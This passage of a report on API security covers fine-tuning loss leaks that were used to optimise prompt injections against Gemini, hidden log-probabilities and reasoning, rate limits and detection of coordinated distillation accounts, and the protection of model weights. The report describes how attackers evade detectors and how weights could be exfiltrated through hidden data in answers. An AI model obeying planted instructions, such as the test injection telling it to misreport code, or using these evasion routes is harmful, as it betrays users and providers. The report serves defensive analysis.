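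OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs before the paper appeared, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues say only that the changes were similar to the defences they had suggested. OpenAI had made a comparable change in 2023, when it stopped developers from combining log-probabilities with echo, an option that repeats the prompt in the output. Developers could still use each separately, but the combination had given them scores for every token of the prompt.

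### How training results helped attackers

Customers use a fine-tuning interface to train their own version of a hosted model on examples of inputs and the outputs they want. During training, the provider reports the loss, a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to produce those outputs. Without the loss, customers can't tell whether the training is working.

Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Fun-tuning* that customers can use the loss reported during fine-tuning to get around an API that hides log-probabilities. For a desired output *y* and an input *x*, the usual loss is −log *P*(*y* | *x*), the log-probability of the output with its sign reversed. If a customer requests fine-tuning that barely changes the model, the reported loss describes the original model. An attacker can then measure how close a planted instruction is to working and use a program to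 improve it by trial and error based on that measurement.

The team tested the idea on two of Google's Gemini models, using 40 prompt injections from PurpleLlama, Meta's collection of security tests. In one, a code comment contained an instruction to misreport what the code does. The attack program left each instruction unchanged and searched for strings of tokens to put before and after it. An attack counted as a success only if the model followed the instruction without mentioning that anything looked odd.

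| Version of the injection | Success against Gemini 1.5 Flash | Success against Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| With added tokens, chosen without the losses | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| With added tokens, chosen using the losses | 65.3% | 82.0% |

The middle row is the fair comparison because Labunets and colleagues kept the best of many attempts for each injection, so even blind changes raised the success rate. The leaked losses added about 21 points for each model, roughly half the total improvement.

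Google did not charge for fine-tuning at the time, and the whole set of attacks cost less than $10. But each injection took 90 training jobs, or about 15 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Injections that tried to send users to a fake password page succeeded only about 10 to 20 percent of the time. Injections developed on the older models worked on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash more than 80 percent of the time, but so did many of those chosen without the losses. Access to the losses therefore helped much less with attacks carried over to that model.

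### Restrictions on fine-tuning

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem in November 2024, and Google restricted two settings in early April 2025. It raised the minimum learning rate, which controls how much each step of training changes the model, from 10⁻⁴⁵ to 10⁻³. This rules out training that leaves the model almost unchanged. Google also raised the minimum batch size, the number of examples the model processes in each step, from one to four, so that each reported loss covers several examples and an attacker can't attribute it to a single one.

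OpenAI started enforcing a higher minimum learning rate around January 2025. Labunets and colleagues noticed because the change interrupted their tests on GPT-4 models. They had not yet reported anything to OpenAI and knew of no explanation for it.

Labunets and colleagues expected restrictions like these to harm honest customers. Google's guide recommended different learning rates for different amounts of data, and another company's guide reported that low rates often make training more stable. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not fine-tune any models under the new limits to see whether the models got worse.

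Some of their other results suggest that a minimum learning rate need not restrict customers much. Google's API reported identical losses for all rates below about 10⁻¹³, which means that training at those rates did essentially nothing, so a provider can forbid them without harming honest customers. How much customers give up depends on how far above that level the provider sets the minimum, and nobody has published a measurement of this for a minimum of 10⁻³.

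The minimum batch size has a clearer drawback. With 40 examples and a batch size of one, the model updates 40 times in each pass through the data and the customer sees 40 losses. With a batch size of four, the model updates only ten times and the customer sees ten losses, each covering four examples. A customer with a small dataset may need more passes, and can no longer find a mislabelled example by looking for an unusually high loss.

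Other restrictions would probably be less effective. Google's API shuffled the training examples but used the same order every time, which the researchers could work out. A new random order for each job would slow the attack, but an attacker could still submit examples one at a time. Some providers scan training data for harmful content, partly because fewer than 100 harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Attackers can evade the scan by encoding their data, and a prompt injection may contain nothing that looks harmful.

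OpenAI is now withdrawing fine-tuning. According to its published timetable, it closed fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it. In July it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Their fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

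*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company explained the decision to developers by saying that its newer models follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Security may also have played a part, but OpenAI did not mention it. Sawers adds that Google and Amazon still offered fine-tuning of Gemini and Claude models in May 2026.

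OpenAI used to promote fine-tuning with the example of Indeed, a job site that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its recommendations to job seekers. By OpenAI's account, this let Indeed shorten its prompts by 80 percent and go from less than one million messages a month to about 20 million. A similar company would now have to put its instructions back into every prompt, making each prompt five times as long. The added expense should be modest, because GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends as a replacement for GPT-4.1, costs only $0.10 per million input tokens, or a tenth of that for recently processed text.

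The money already spent is harder to recover. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one customer with models based on GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the retirement meant they had wasted their money. The customer already had few models to choose from, since OpenAI offered only versions of GPT-4.1, a family it released in 2025, for ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

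### Which scores are still available

OpenAI's strongest models no longer return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove them from any request in which the model reasons before answering. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna let developers turn reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also require reasoning. By contrast, developers could get scores for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, as one of them confirmed in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*

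In 2025, Microsoft listed logit bias and log-probabilities as unsupported on the reasoning models it offers. Every attack that Carlini and colleagues described needs logit bias, so none would work on a model with these restrictions.

OpenAI has not said whether that was the aim. Its *Changelog* entry for the release of GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, 2026, lists the lack of log-probabilities among the changes for developers to consider but gives no reason. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer guessed that the company wanted to hide information. A technical reason is also plausible. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of the final word mostly reflects how strongly the reasoning favored that answer, and may be close to 100 percent even if the reasoning was wrong. The changelog entry also says that developers can no longer adjust the temperature, which controls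 how random the model's choices are. Carlini and colleagues had warned that this setting could leak logits too, but its removal is not evidence that OpenAI acted on the warning.

Google's position on log-probabilities is less clear. At the time of the fine-tuning experiments, its main Gemini API returned none, while Vertex AI, its platform for businesses, returned the average log-probability for each answer. In the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin asked about using log-probabilities through an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's models, and was told this was not yet possible.

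Developers mainly lose an easy way to measure a model's confidence. Suppose a company uses a model to sort customer emails into complaints, orders and questions. If the interface returns log-probabilities, the company's software can accept labels with a probability above 95 percent and send the rest to a person. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that labels with a stated probability of 95 percent are right about 95 percent of the time. The company can check calibration on a few hundred emails that staff have already labelled, and adjust its threshold if the probabilities are too high or too low.

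Developers relied on log-probabilities. The one who started the thread about GPT-5 had to drop them when moving from GPT-4o, and asked what else could provide a confidence score. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer was using them to judge classification labels with reasoning turned off. The scores disappeared when the developer also requested answers in a fixed data format, which is how most developers would want their software to receive a label.

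The alternatives to log-probabilities are worse or more expensive. A developer can ask the model to state its confidence, but then has to check how reliable that number is. They can send the same email ten times and count how often the labels agree, but this costs about ten times as much and distinguishes only 11 levels of confidence. Or they can use a smaller model that still reports log-probabilities and accept more mistakes. A developer who does none of these must either have people review more emails or let more errors through.

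### Why providers hide the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI does not return this reasoning through its API, but charges for it at the same rate as the answer. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the hidden reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. If a request reaches its token limit during the reasoning, the customer pays and gets no answer. The guide advises developers to start by reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost up to 25 cents per request.

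Developers can ask for a summary of the reasoning instead. For its latest models, OpenAI first requires them to verify their organisation, which it says ensures "safe deployment". Anthropic likewise leaves out the reasoning of Claude 5 and later models unless a developer requests a summary. Developers can't always avoid hidden reasoning by turning reasoning off. On Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, trying to do so returns an error, according to Anthropic's migration guide.

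OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to the company's open-weight models, advises people who run these models not to show the raw reasoning to their users, though they can read all of it themselves. The reasoning may contain harmful content that the final answer leaves out. It may also reveal information the operator wanted to keep private, such as the rules in its instructions to the model. For example, a shop's chatbot might reason about the largest discount it is allowed to offer before proposing a smaller one.

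Providers also have a commercial motive for showing summaries instead of full reasoning text. The full text shows how a model reached its answer, which makes it valuable to competitors for distillation. A summary is much less useful for that, but it still lets honest developers see roughly what the model did.

When OpenAI hides a model's reasoning from developers, it can return an encrypted copy, which the developer's software sends back with the next request so that the model can continue where it left off. The API discards the copy if the developer switches to a different model family or passes it to another organisation. From GPT-6.2 onwards, the API also discards it if the developer has edited an earlier part of the conversation, for example to shorten a long search result. Anthropic has a similar check on edits to earlier turns in Claude Fable 5.2, which returns an error and can break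 existing software. These checks make it harder to move hidden reasoning into a new conversation and trick a model into repeating it, but they also restrict ordinary ways of managing a long task.

### What users lose without it

Debugging suffers most. If an agent sends the wrong email, its final message often doesn't show whether it misunderstood the user, misread a document or obeyed a planted instruction. A good summary of its reasoning may, but developers can't count on getting one. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, several developers reported requesting detailed summaries from OpenAI's o3 model and often receiving empty ones. At least one wanted the summaries for debugging.

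Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a similar problem in July 2026. The reasoning summaries first turned into blank placeholders, and after OpenAI fixed that, users still got only short headings. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a developer gave the same coin-weighing puzzle to the same model through Codex and through the paid API. Codex returned headings such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle", while the API returned whole paragraphs about what the model was trying to do.

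According to the developer's figures, the API charged for 3,305 output tokens, of which 2,588 (78 percent) were reasoning that the customer could not read. OpenAI did not explain in the thread why the summaries in Codex were shorter. The developer doubted that security was the reason, since anyone could still get the detailed version by paying for the API.

Summaries can also replace text that developers expect to see in full. Agents often write short comments between actions, such as which file they will check next. *Fable 5 as an agent*, a forum post from June 2026, quotes a guide from Amazon, which offers Claude models through its Bedrock service. According to the guide, the server summarises these comments on Claude Fable 5 and returns them as part of the reasoning. The post reports finding no way to turn this off and no mention of it in Anthropic's documentation. A developer who reads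 the log of a long task may therefore see paraphrases of all the agent's messages except the last.

For researchers, the loss depends on the question. They can study how models generally reason using OpenAI's open-weight models, which the company released with their full reasoning partly for safety research. But if they want to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra considered a planted instruction before rejecting it, they have only the summary of its reasoning and can't check what was left out. Outside researchers looking for prompt injections have to work from the agent's answers and actions, without the full reasoning available to OpenAI's automated attacker.

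## Can query limits, added costs and identity checks stop attackers who use the ordinary interface?

Even if a provider hides scores and reasoning, an attacker can train a copy of the model on the answers customers receive. The attacker's requests can look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which an honest business might also send. According to Anthropic, the attack becomes visible only when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

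A single request rarely shows whether it comes from an attacker or a customer, so any control on requests affects both. Such a control is worthwhile only if it raises attackers' costs much faster than customers' costs.

### Rate limits and prices

A rate limit caps the number of requests a user can send in a given time. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a software-security organisation, calculates that an attack needing 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query a minute, which gives the provider time to notice it. Some evasion techniques need fewer than 1,000 queries, which would take less than 17 hours. A strict limit does little harm where people send requests slowly anyway, as in medical imaging, but it is unsuitable for an emergency dispatch system or for security software that has to inspect all of a network's traffic.

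Copying a language model usually takes many more queries. Suppose an attacker wants a million answers at one cent each, and the provider limits each account to 1,000 requests a day. With one account, the job takes 1,000 days and costs $10,000. With 100 accounts it takes ten days, and if a fake account costs $5, the accounts add only $500. In general, if each answer costs *p*, each account costs *a*, and the daily limit per account is *L*, an attacker who needs *Q* answers and opens *K* accounts waits *Q* / (*KL*) days and pays *Qp* + *Ka*.

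A limit per account is only as effective as the check at sign-up, because an attacker can open more accounts. If the provider halves the limit, the attacker can still finish in ten days by opening another 100 accounts for $500, but every customer who needs more than 500 requests a day loses part of the service. Doubling the price costs the attacker another $10,000 and doubles every customer's bill. An identity check that raises the cost of a fake account from $5 to $100 adds $9,500 to the cost of 100 accounts, and an honest customer goes through it only once.

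Attackers need little skill to split their queries among accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites an open-source gateway with a mode that rotates requests among several access keys. OWASP also recommends a cap on total use across all accounts, which attackers can't avoid by opening more accounts. But heavy legitimate use can trigger this cap too, and whatever the cause, honest customers then have to wait along with any attackers.

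Some projects need so few answers that no tolerable limit would stop them. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used them to build 10,750 training examples for a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Under the limit in the invented example, one account could collect 5,000 answers in five days.

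### Making users solve puzzles

A provider could instead require more computation from suspicious users than from ordinary ones. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) proposed making the user's computer solve a puzzle before the provider releases an answer. The puzzles get harder for users who seem to be drawing unusual amounts of information out of the model. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested a similar requirement in 1993 to deter junk mail.

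To estimate the information, the method borrows from differential privacy, a branch of mathematics that measures how much an answer reveals about the data behind it. The provider trains many separate models, called teachers, on parts of its training data and lets them vote on the label for each query. If nearly all of them agree, the answer reveals little about any one part of the data. A close vote reveals more. The privacy cost of a query depends on the chance that random noise added to the votes would change the winning label, which Dziedzic and colleagues calculate as

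½ Σᵢ erfc((*w* − *n*ᵢ) / 2σ)

Here *w* is the number of votes for the winner, *n*ᵢ the number for each losing label and σ the amount of noise. The function erfc is 1 when the vote is tied and falls quickly towards zero as the winner's lead grows. With 250 teachers, two labels and σ = 10, the chance is practically zero for a vote of 240 to 10 and about 24 percent for a vote of 130 to 120.

The provider adds the cost of each query to the user's running total, then compares that total with what an ordinary customer would have reached after the same number of queries. The puzzle's intended solving time grows exponentially with the gap between the two totals. The puzzle is a version of HashCash, which Bitcoin also uses. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer tries different endings until the hash of the whole string starts with *k* zero bits. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on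 average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The server needs only one hash to check the solution, and then it returns the label.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the method on classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), small pictures of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10), and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST). For the first three, the table shows how many times longer a set of queries took with the puzzles than without them.

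| User | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| Attacker with unrelated photographs (Knockoff) | 289 | 40 | 161 |
| Attacker with computer-generated images (DataFree) | 19 | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| Attacker with the same kind of images as a customer (MixMatch) | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.24 |

Attackers who used unsuitable images had to wait far longer, while customers hardly noticed. But the method did nothing against MixMatch, the attack that produced the best copies. With 8,000 queries, MixMatch built a digit reader that was right 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.4 percent for the original. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that an attacker may be unable to collect suitable images. That is a real obstacle to copying a specialised medical classifier, but not a general chatbot.

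The large ratios can also represent modest delays. The 289-fold slowdown turned 74 seconds into about six hours, which a company could easily spare. An attacker can split the puzzles among many machines, while an honest user with an old laptop waits longer than one with a fast computer. The provider also has to train the teacher models and run them on every query.

Multiple accounts weaken this control too. If an attacker divides the queries evenly among 1,000 accounts, the gap on each is about a thousandth of what it would be on one account. Puzzle time grows exponentially with the gap, so the total work falls sharply. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested basing each puzzle on the current query instead of a running total, but left this for future work. It is also unclear how to apply the method to language models, because it relies on teachers voting on a small set of labels, which is hard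 to do for a page of code.

### Looking for accounts that act together

If a detector flags the right accounts, most customers face no added costs. Older detectors examine one account at a time. PRADA, from 2019, looks for sequences of queries with unusual distances between them. Dziedzic and colleagues note that it fails against attackers who send only natural images. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), PRADA and a similar detector, SEAT, assume that the entire attack comes from one account, and such assumptions do not carry over directly to text.

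Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied attackers who use many accounts and have removed links between them such as shared payment details, leaving the provider only the text of their requests to examine. Khilar used real chatbot conversations, treated each internet address as an account and replaced 50 accounts with simulated attackers. Together these sent about 1,640 queries a week, and none sent more than a typical user. The detector converts each account's queries into numbers describing their topics, adjusts for what was normal in the previous four weeks, and looks for a group of accounts that deviate in the same direction. Khilar finalized the detector's design before testing it on 17 weeks of data not used to develop it.

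When the attackers took their questions from a published maths dataset, the best detector caught them every time. In earlier tests, detectors that looked at one account at a time had caught almost none. When half of the attackers' queries were ordinary chat, the best detector still caught 57 percent of the campaigns in the main test and up to 96 percent in other versions. It raised false alarms about 2 percent of the time, twice the target.

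Attackers who started with little traffic and increased it slowly made it part of the record of normal use, which cut the detection rate from 98 to 32 percent. Attackers who sent only real users' prompts, half of them about maths, escaped detection at least 96 percent of the time.

In one experiment, evading detection made the stolen answers less useful for training. Khilar trained a small language model on answers from each type of campaign and tested it on school maths problems. The model scored 3.5 percent before training and gained 10.4 points from 3,000 answers to the easily detected dataset questions. The most successful campaign that evaded every detector added 4.4 points. But another small model already had the skill and mainly needed to learn the answer format. It gained 9.8 points from 100 answers, and disguised prompts worked equally well. A large developer training an already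 capable model may be closer to this second case.

False alarms fall on honest customers who test models. Khilar simulated a team running a standard maths test from ten accounts, and the best detector flagged the team every time. Companies run such tests to choose between models, and researchers run them to study models' abilities.

Better software can't remove this problem. Suppose that in one week out of ten, a group of honest customers sends the same mix of queries as a campaign would. If the provider accepts false alarms in only 1 percent of weeks, no detector that relies on queries alone can catch more than 10 percent of such campaigns, because it would flag the honest group at the same rate in the weeks when the queries match.

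Real services would also be harder to monitor than the simulated one. Attackers made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts in each test, whereas 50 attackers among 100,000 customers would be 0.05 percent. When attackers made up 2.5 percent of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that caught enough of them without too many false alarms. The method worked much better with other evidence. Given 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, which a provider might have linked through payments or network addresses, it found at least 96 percent of the whole campaign, though Khilar also supplied the campaign's size.

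### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Real campaigns have left more clues than Khilar's simulated attackers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic identified the companies mainly from IP addresses and request metadata. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

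OpenAI and Google also reported attacks that month. Google's example involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House made this accusation against foreign groups in April. Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Some details are imprecise. The advisory dates DeepSeek's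 campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025, but the models it says DeepSeek copied include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until late September 2025.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest campaign with published figures, which it attributes to Alibaba. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. With a daily limit of 100 requests per account, the campaign would have needed about 30,000 accounts to sustain that rate. That would have been a serious obstacle, but Anthropic had already found a single proxy network running more than 20,000. Many honest developers also need more than 100 requests a day, especially if they use coding agents.

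Even a much lower limit would not have stopped another operation that Khilar cites from Anthropic's report. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests from real users in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. Because real users wrote the requests, a detector may not be able to flag them by their wording. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own models' conversations with users into Claude and trained on Claude's replies. Some of the forwarded conversations contained names, email addresses and company data.

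China rejects the accusations. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) quotes an embassy spokesperson who called them a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry. NDTV reports that in private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The dispute is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of use. Distillation itself is not illegal, and American laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

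Sources also disagree about how much the campaigns helped. One US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of exchanges can't settle this, because it doesn't show how much training on them improved a model.

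### Identity checks, regional blocks and bans

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Developers get around this through proxy services known as transfer stations, which open accounts with false identities and stolen cards and resell the access. The network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, making the campaign harder to spot. Some proxies also use access keys stolen from real companies. Because those keys belong to established customers, identity checks at sign-up do not stop their use, and higher prices may only increase the victim's bill.

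In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened identity checks for education, security research and start-up accounts, the types that fraudsters most often exploited. Even a sound check identifies only the person who opened the account. Someone used one account to draft a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, and Anthropic traced the account to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

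Bans have a similar weakness. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Alibaba still had to acquire those accounts, but Anthropic has not said what a replacement account costs, so it is hard to tell whether bans are a serious expense for distillers.

The agencies also recommend stronger identity checks and closer monitoring. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' warning signs, which include use around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage. An honest company that leaves agents working overnight could show both signs. The agencies also want providers to share network addresses, query volumes and timing patterns, because a campaign spread over several services may look harmless to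 each provider.

The agencies' most contentious advice is to give suspected distillers worse answers, or send them to a weaker model, without telling them. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling may blame the model for the worse answers, or build a product on them, whereas a banned customer would at least know to appeal. The agencies say that providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour in this way, but other honest customers would get no such notice. Distillers may be more likely than these customers to detect the change, since, according to the advisory, they already test the quality of answers for signs of countermeasures.

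Anthropic reported better results in October. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. By then, the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that it had also restricted the movement of reasoning between accounts, added a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, capped persistent offenders' usage and begun billing them for blocked queries. The classifier is a learned filter, so the improvement can't be credited to ordinary controls alone. The figure covers only the hidden reasoning, and distillers can still train on Claude's visible answers.

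Billing for blocked queries comes closest to raising prices faster for attackers than for customers. If a filter blocked 99 out of 100 extraction attempts, an attacker would pay for about 100 queries per success. Under the same rule, a customer who had one request in 1,000 blocked would pay about 0.1 percent more per answer. The attacker's bill may still be small. Anthropic described one laboratory that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful ones in a larger attack. At ten cents a request, those 12,000 requests would have cost about $1,200.

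Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests. That figure doesn't cover account bans, and the company has not said how many honest customers it banned by mistake while pursuing distillers, or what the staff and identity checks cost. It says it turned away "significant revenue" and trillions of tokens of traffic, but doesn't say how much revenue. Much of that revenue came from the networks it was trying to exclude, so losing it is a cost to Anthropic but not to honest customers.

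By September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, which is sold to the general public.

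## What does it cost to keep a model's weights locked up?

Someone who copies Claude's weights gets the model itself, rather than the imitation a company gets by distilling it, and can run it without the provider's rate limits, identity checks or bans. The thief also escapes the classifiers that screen conversations, because these are separate programs on the provider's servers.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), drew on interviews with 32 experts to examine how to prevent such thefts. It found at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running a stolen model costs far less. RAND put the computing cost at less than $0.005 per 1,000 tokens, so a million answers of 500 tokens each would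 cost under $2,500.

### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights can query the model as often as their hardware allows, without anyone else seeing the queries. They can also compute exact gradients instead of estimating them. For a language model, gradients indicate which prompt changes are most likely to produce the answer they want.

Retraining is probably the most dangerous use of stolen weights. A thief can train away the model's refusals with a small set of harmful examples, with no provider scanning the data.

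Locking up the weights makes all of these attacks harder without changing the model, so the loss of accuracy in Raff and colleagues' break-even formula is zero. But it doesn't protect against malicious emails that an agent reads, or jailbreaks that work through the ordinary interface. Attackers can also develop an attack on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then try it on a closed one.

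Locking up a model's weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to build better models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of it.

### Fewer people and programs with access

Anyone who can read the weights can leak them, and so can a hacker who takes over that person's account. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to roughly the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

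In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to end permanent access to its weights. An employee who needed them would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. Access would then be temporary and come with as few permissions as possible. The company also planned to set out fake weights as bait for intruders. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, reports more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights.

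If a colleague must approve each request for access to the weights, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or has to deceive the approver. Approvals also take up staff time. Suppose 20 researchers each make two requests a day, and each request takes an approver five minutes and keeps the researcher waiting for 15. Approvers then spend more than three hours a day on requests, and researchers lose a total of ten hours waiting.

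An interface that lets researchers run standard tests on a model without being able to copy its weights can eliminate many requests for special permission. RAND thought such interfaces could greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. But someone has to build and maintain them, and an unusual experiment may need a kind of access that the designers did not expect.

Programs need similar restrictions, because malicious code can usually read whatever the user running it can. RAND recommends that code with access to the weights be simple and contain as little outside software as possible. This is inconvenient for researchers, who often rely on open-source libraries and may rewrite an experiment several times a day.

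### Limits on outgoing data

Weights take up far more space than most secrets, which gives defenders an advantage. If a model's file contains *M* bytes and the network lets out *B* bits per second, a full copy takes at least 8*M* / *B* seconds. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it out in 13 minutes. A limit of 100 megabits per second would increase this to 22 hours, and one megabit per second to 93 days.

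Even the strictest of these limits, one megabit per second, leaves plenty of room for text. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the company could send about 40 answers a second, or 3.6 million a day. A one-megabyte image would take eight seconds. Sending the model to another data centre would take the company the same 93 days it would take a thief, unless staff carried the file there on a disk.

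Training one model at several sites would be affected most, because the sites must keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the most secure laboratories, concede that their proposed limit may make such training infeasible. They describe a workaround, which they call speculative, in which the sites synchronise once a day by exchanging encrypted disks. They also suggest saving capacity by removing a model's reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the secure area.

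A large public service can't use such a low limit. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a one-terabyte model whose servers send out about a terabyte a day. The limit has to be at least that high, so a thief who controlled the servers and could use all the traffic would copy out the weights in about a day.

One solution is to check whether the model's answers contain hidden data. A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens. If a second server knows those numbers and repeats the calculation, it can work out which tokens the model could plausibly have chosen. A thief who hides data in the answers has to choose among those few tokens or risk detection. In tests with a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, this left less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity for hidden data.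 A theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200, and by then the model might no longer be worth stealing.

The second server doesn't have to check every answer, and checking an answer takes less computing than writing one. But the provider has to protect that server from the same intruder, and staff have to act on its warnings. Thieves can also compress the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this could shorten a theft from months to days, so a limit based on the full file size may protect much less than it seems to.

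RAND's experts argued heatedly over limits on how much data can leave a system. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and easy to combine with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Either view could be right, depending on whether a system sends out short answers or has to exchange whole models. In 2025, Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time. Introducing them had already made the company find out how data was leaving its systems.

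### Encryption while the model is running

Ordinary disk encryption protects weights only until a program loads them. Confidential computing extends the protection to a running model. The hardware sets aside an area of memory that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read, and it encrypts data travelling between the processor and the graphics chips (GPUs). It also produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, which the owner of the weights can check before trusting the machine with them. This process is called attestation.

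RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in mid-2024 RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production. Three later studies measured how much it slows models down on NVIDIA chips. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, repeatedly swapped models in and out of a GPU's memory. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, kept one model loaded and sent it requests at a steady rate. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the newer B200 chip.

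| Study and date | Chips | Model and task | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, May 2025 | One H100 | Several models, swapped in and out of memory | 31–41% |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% |
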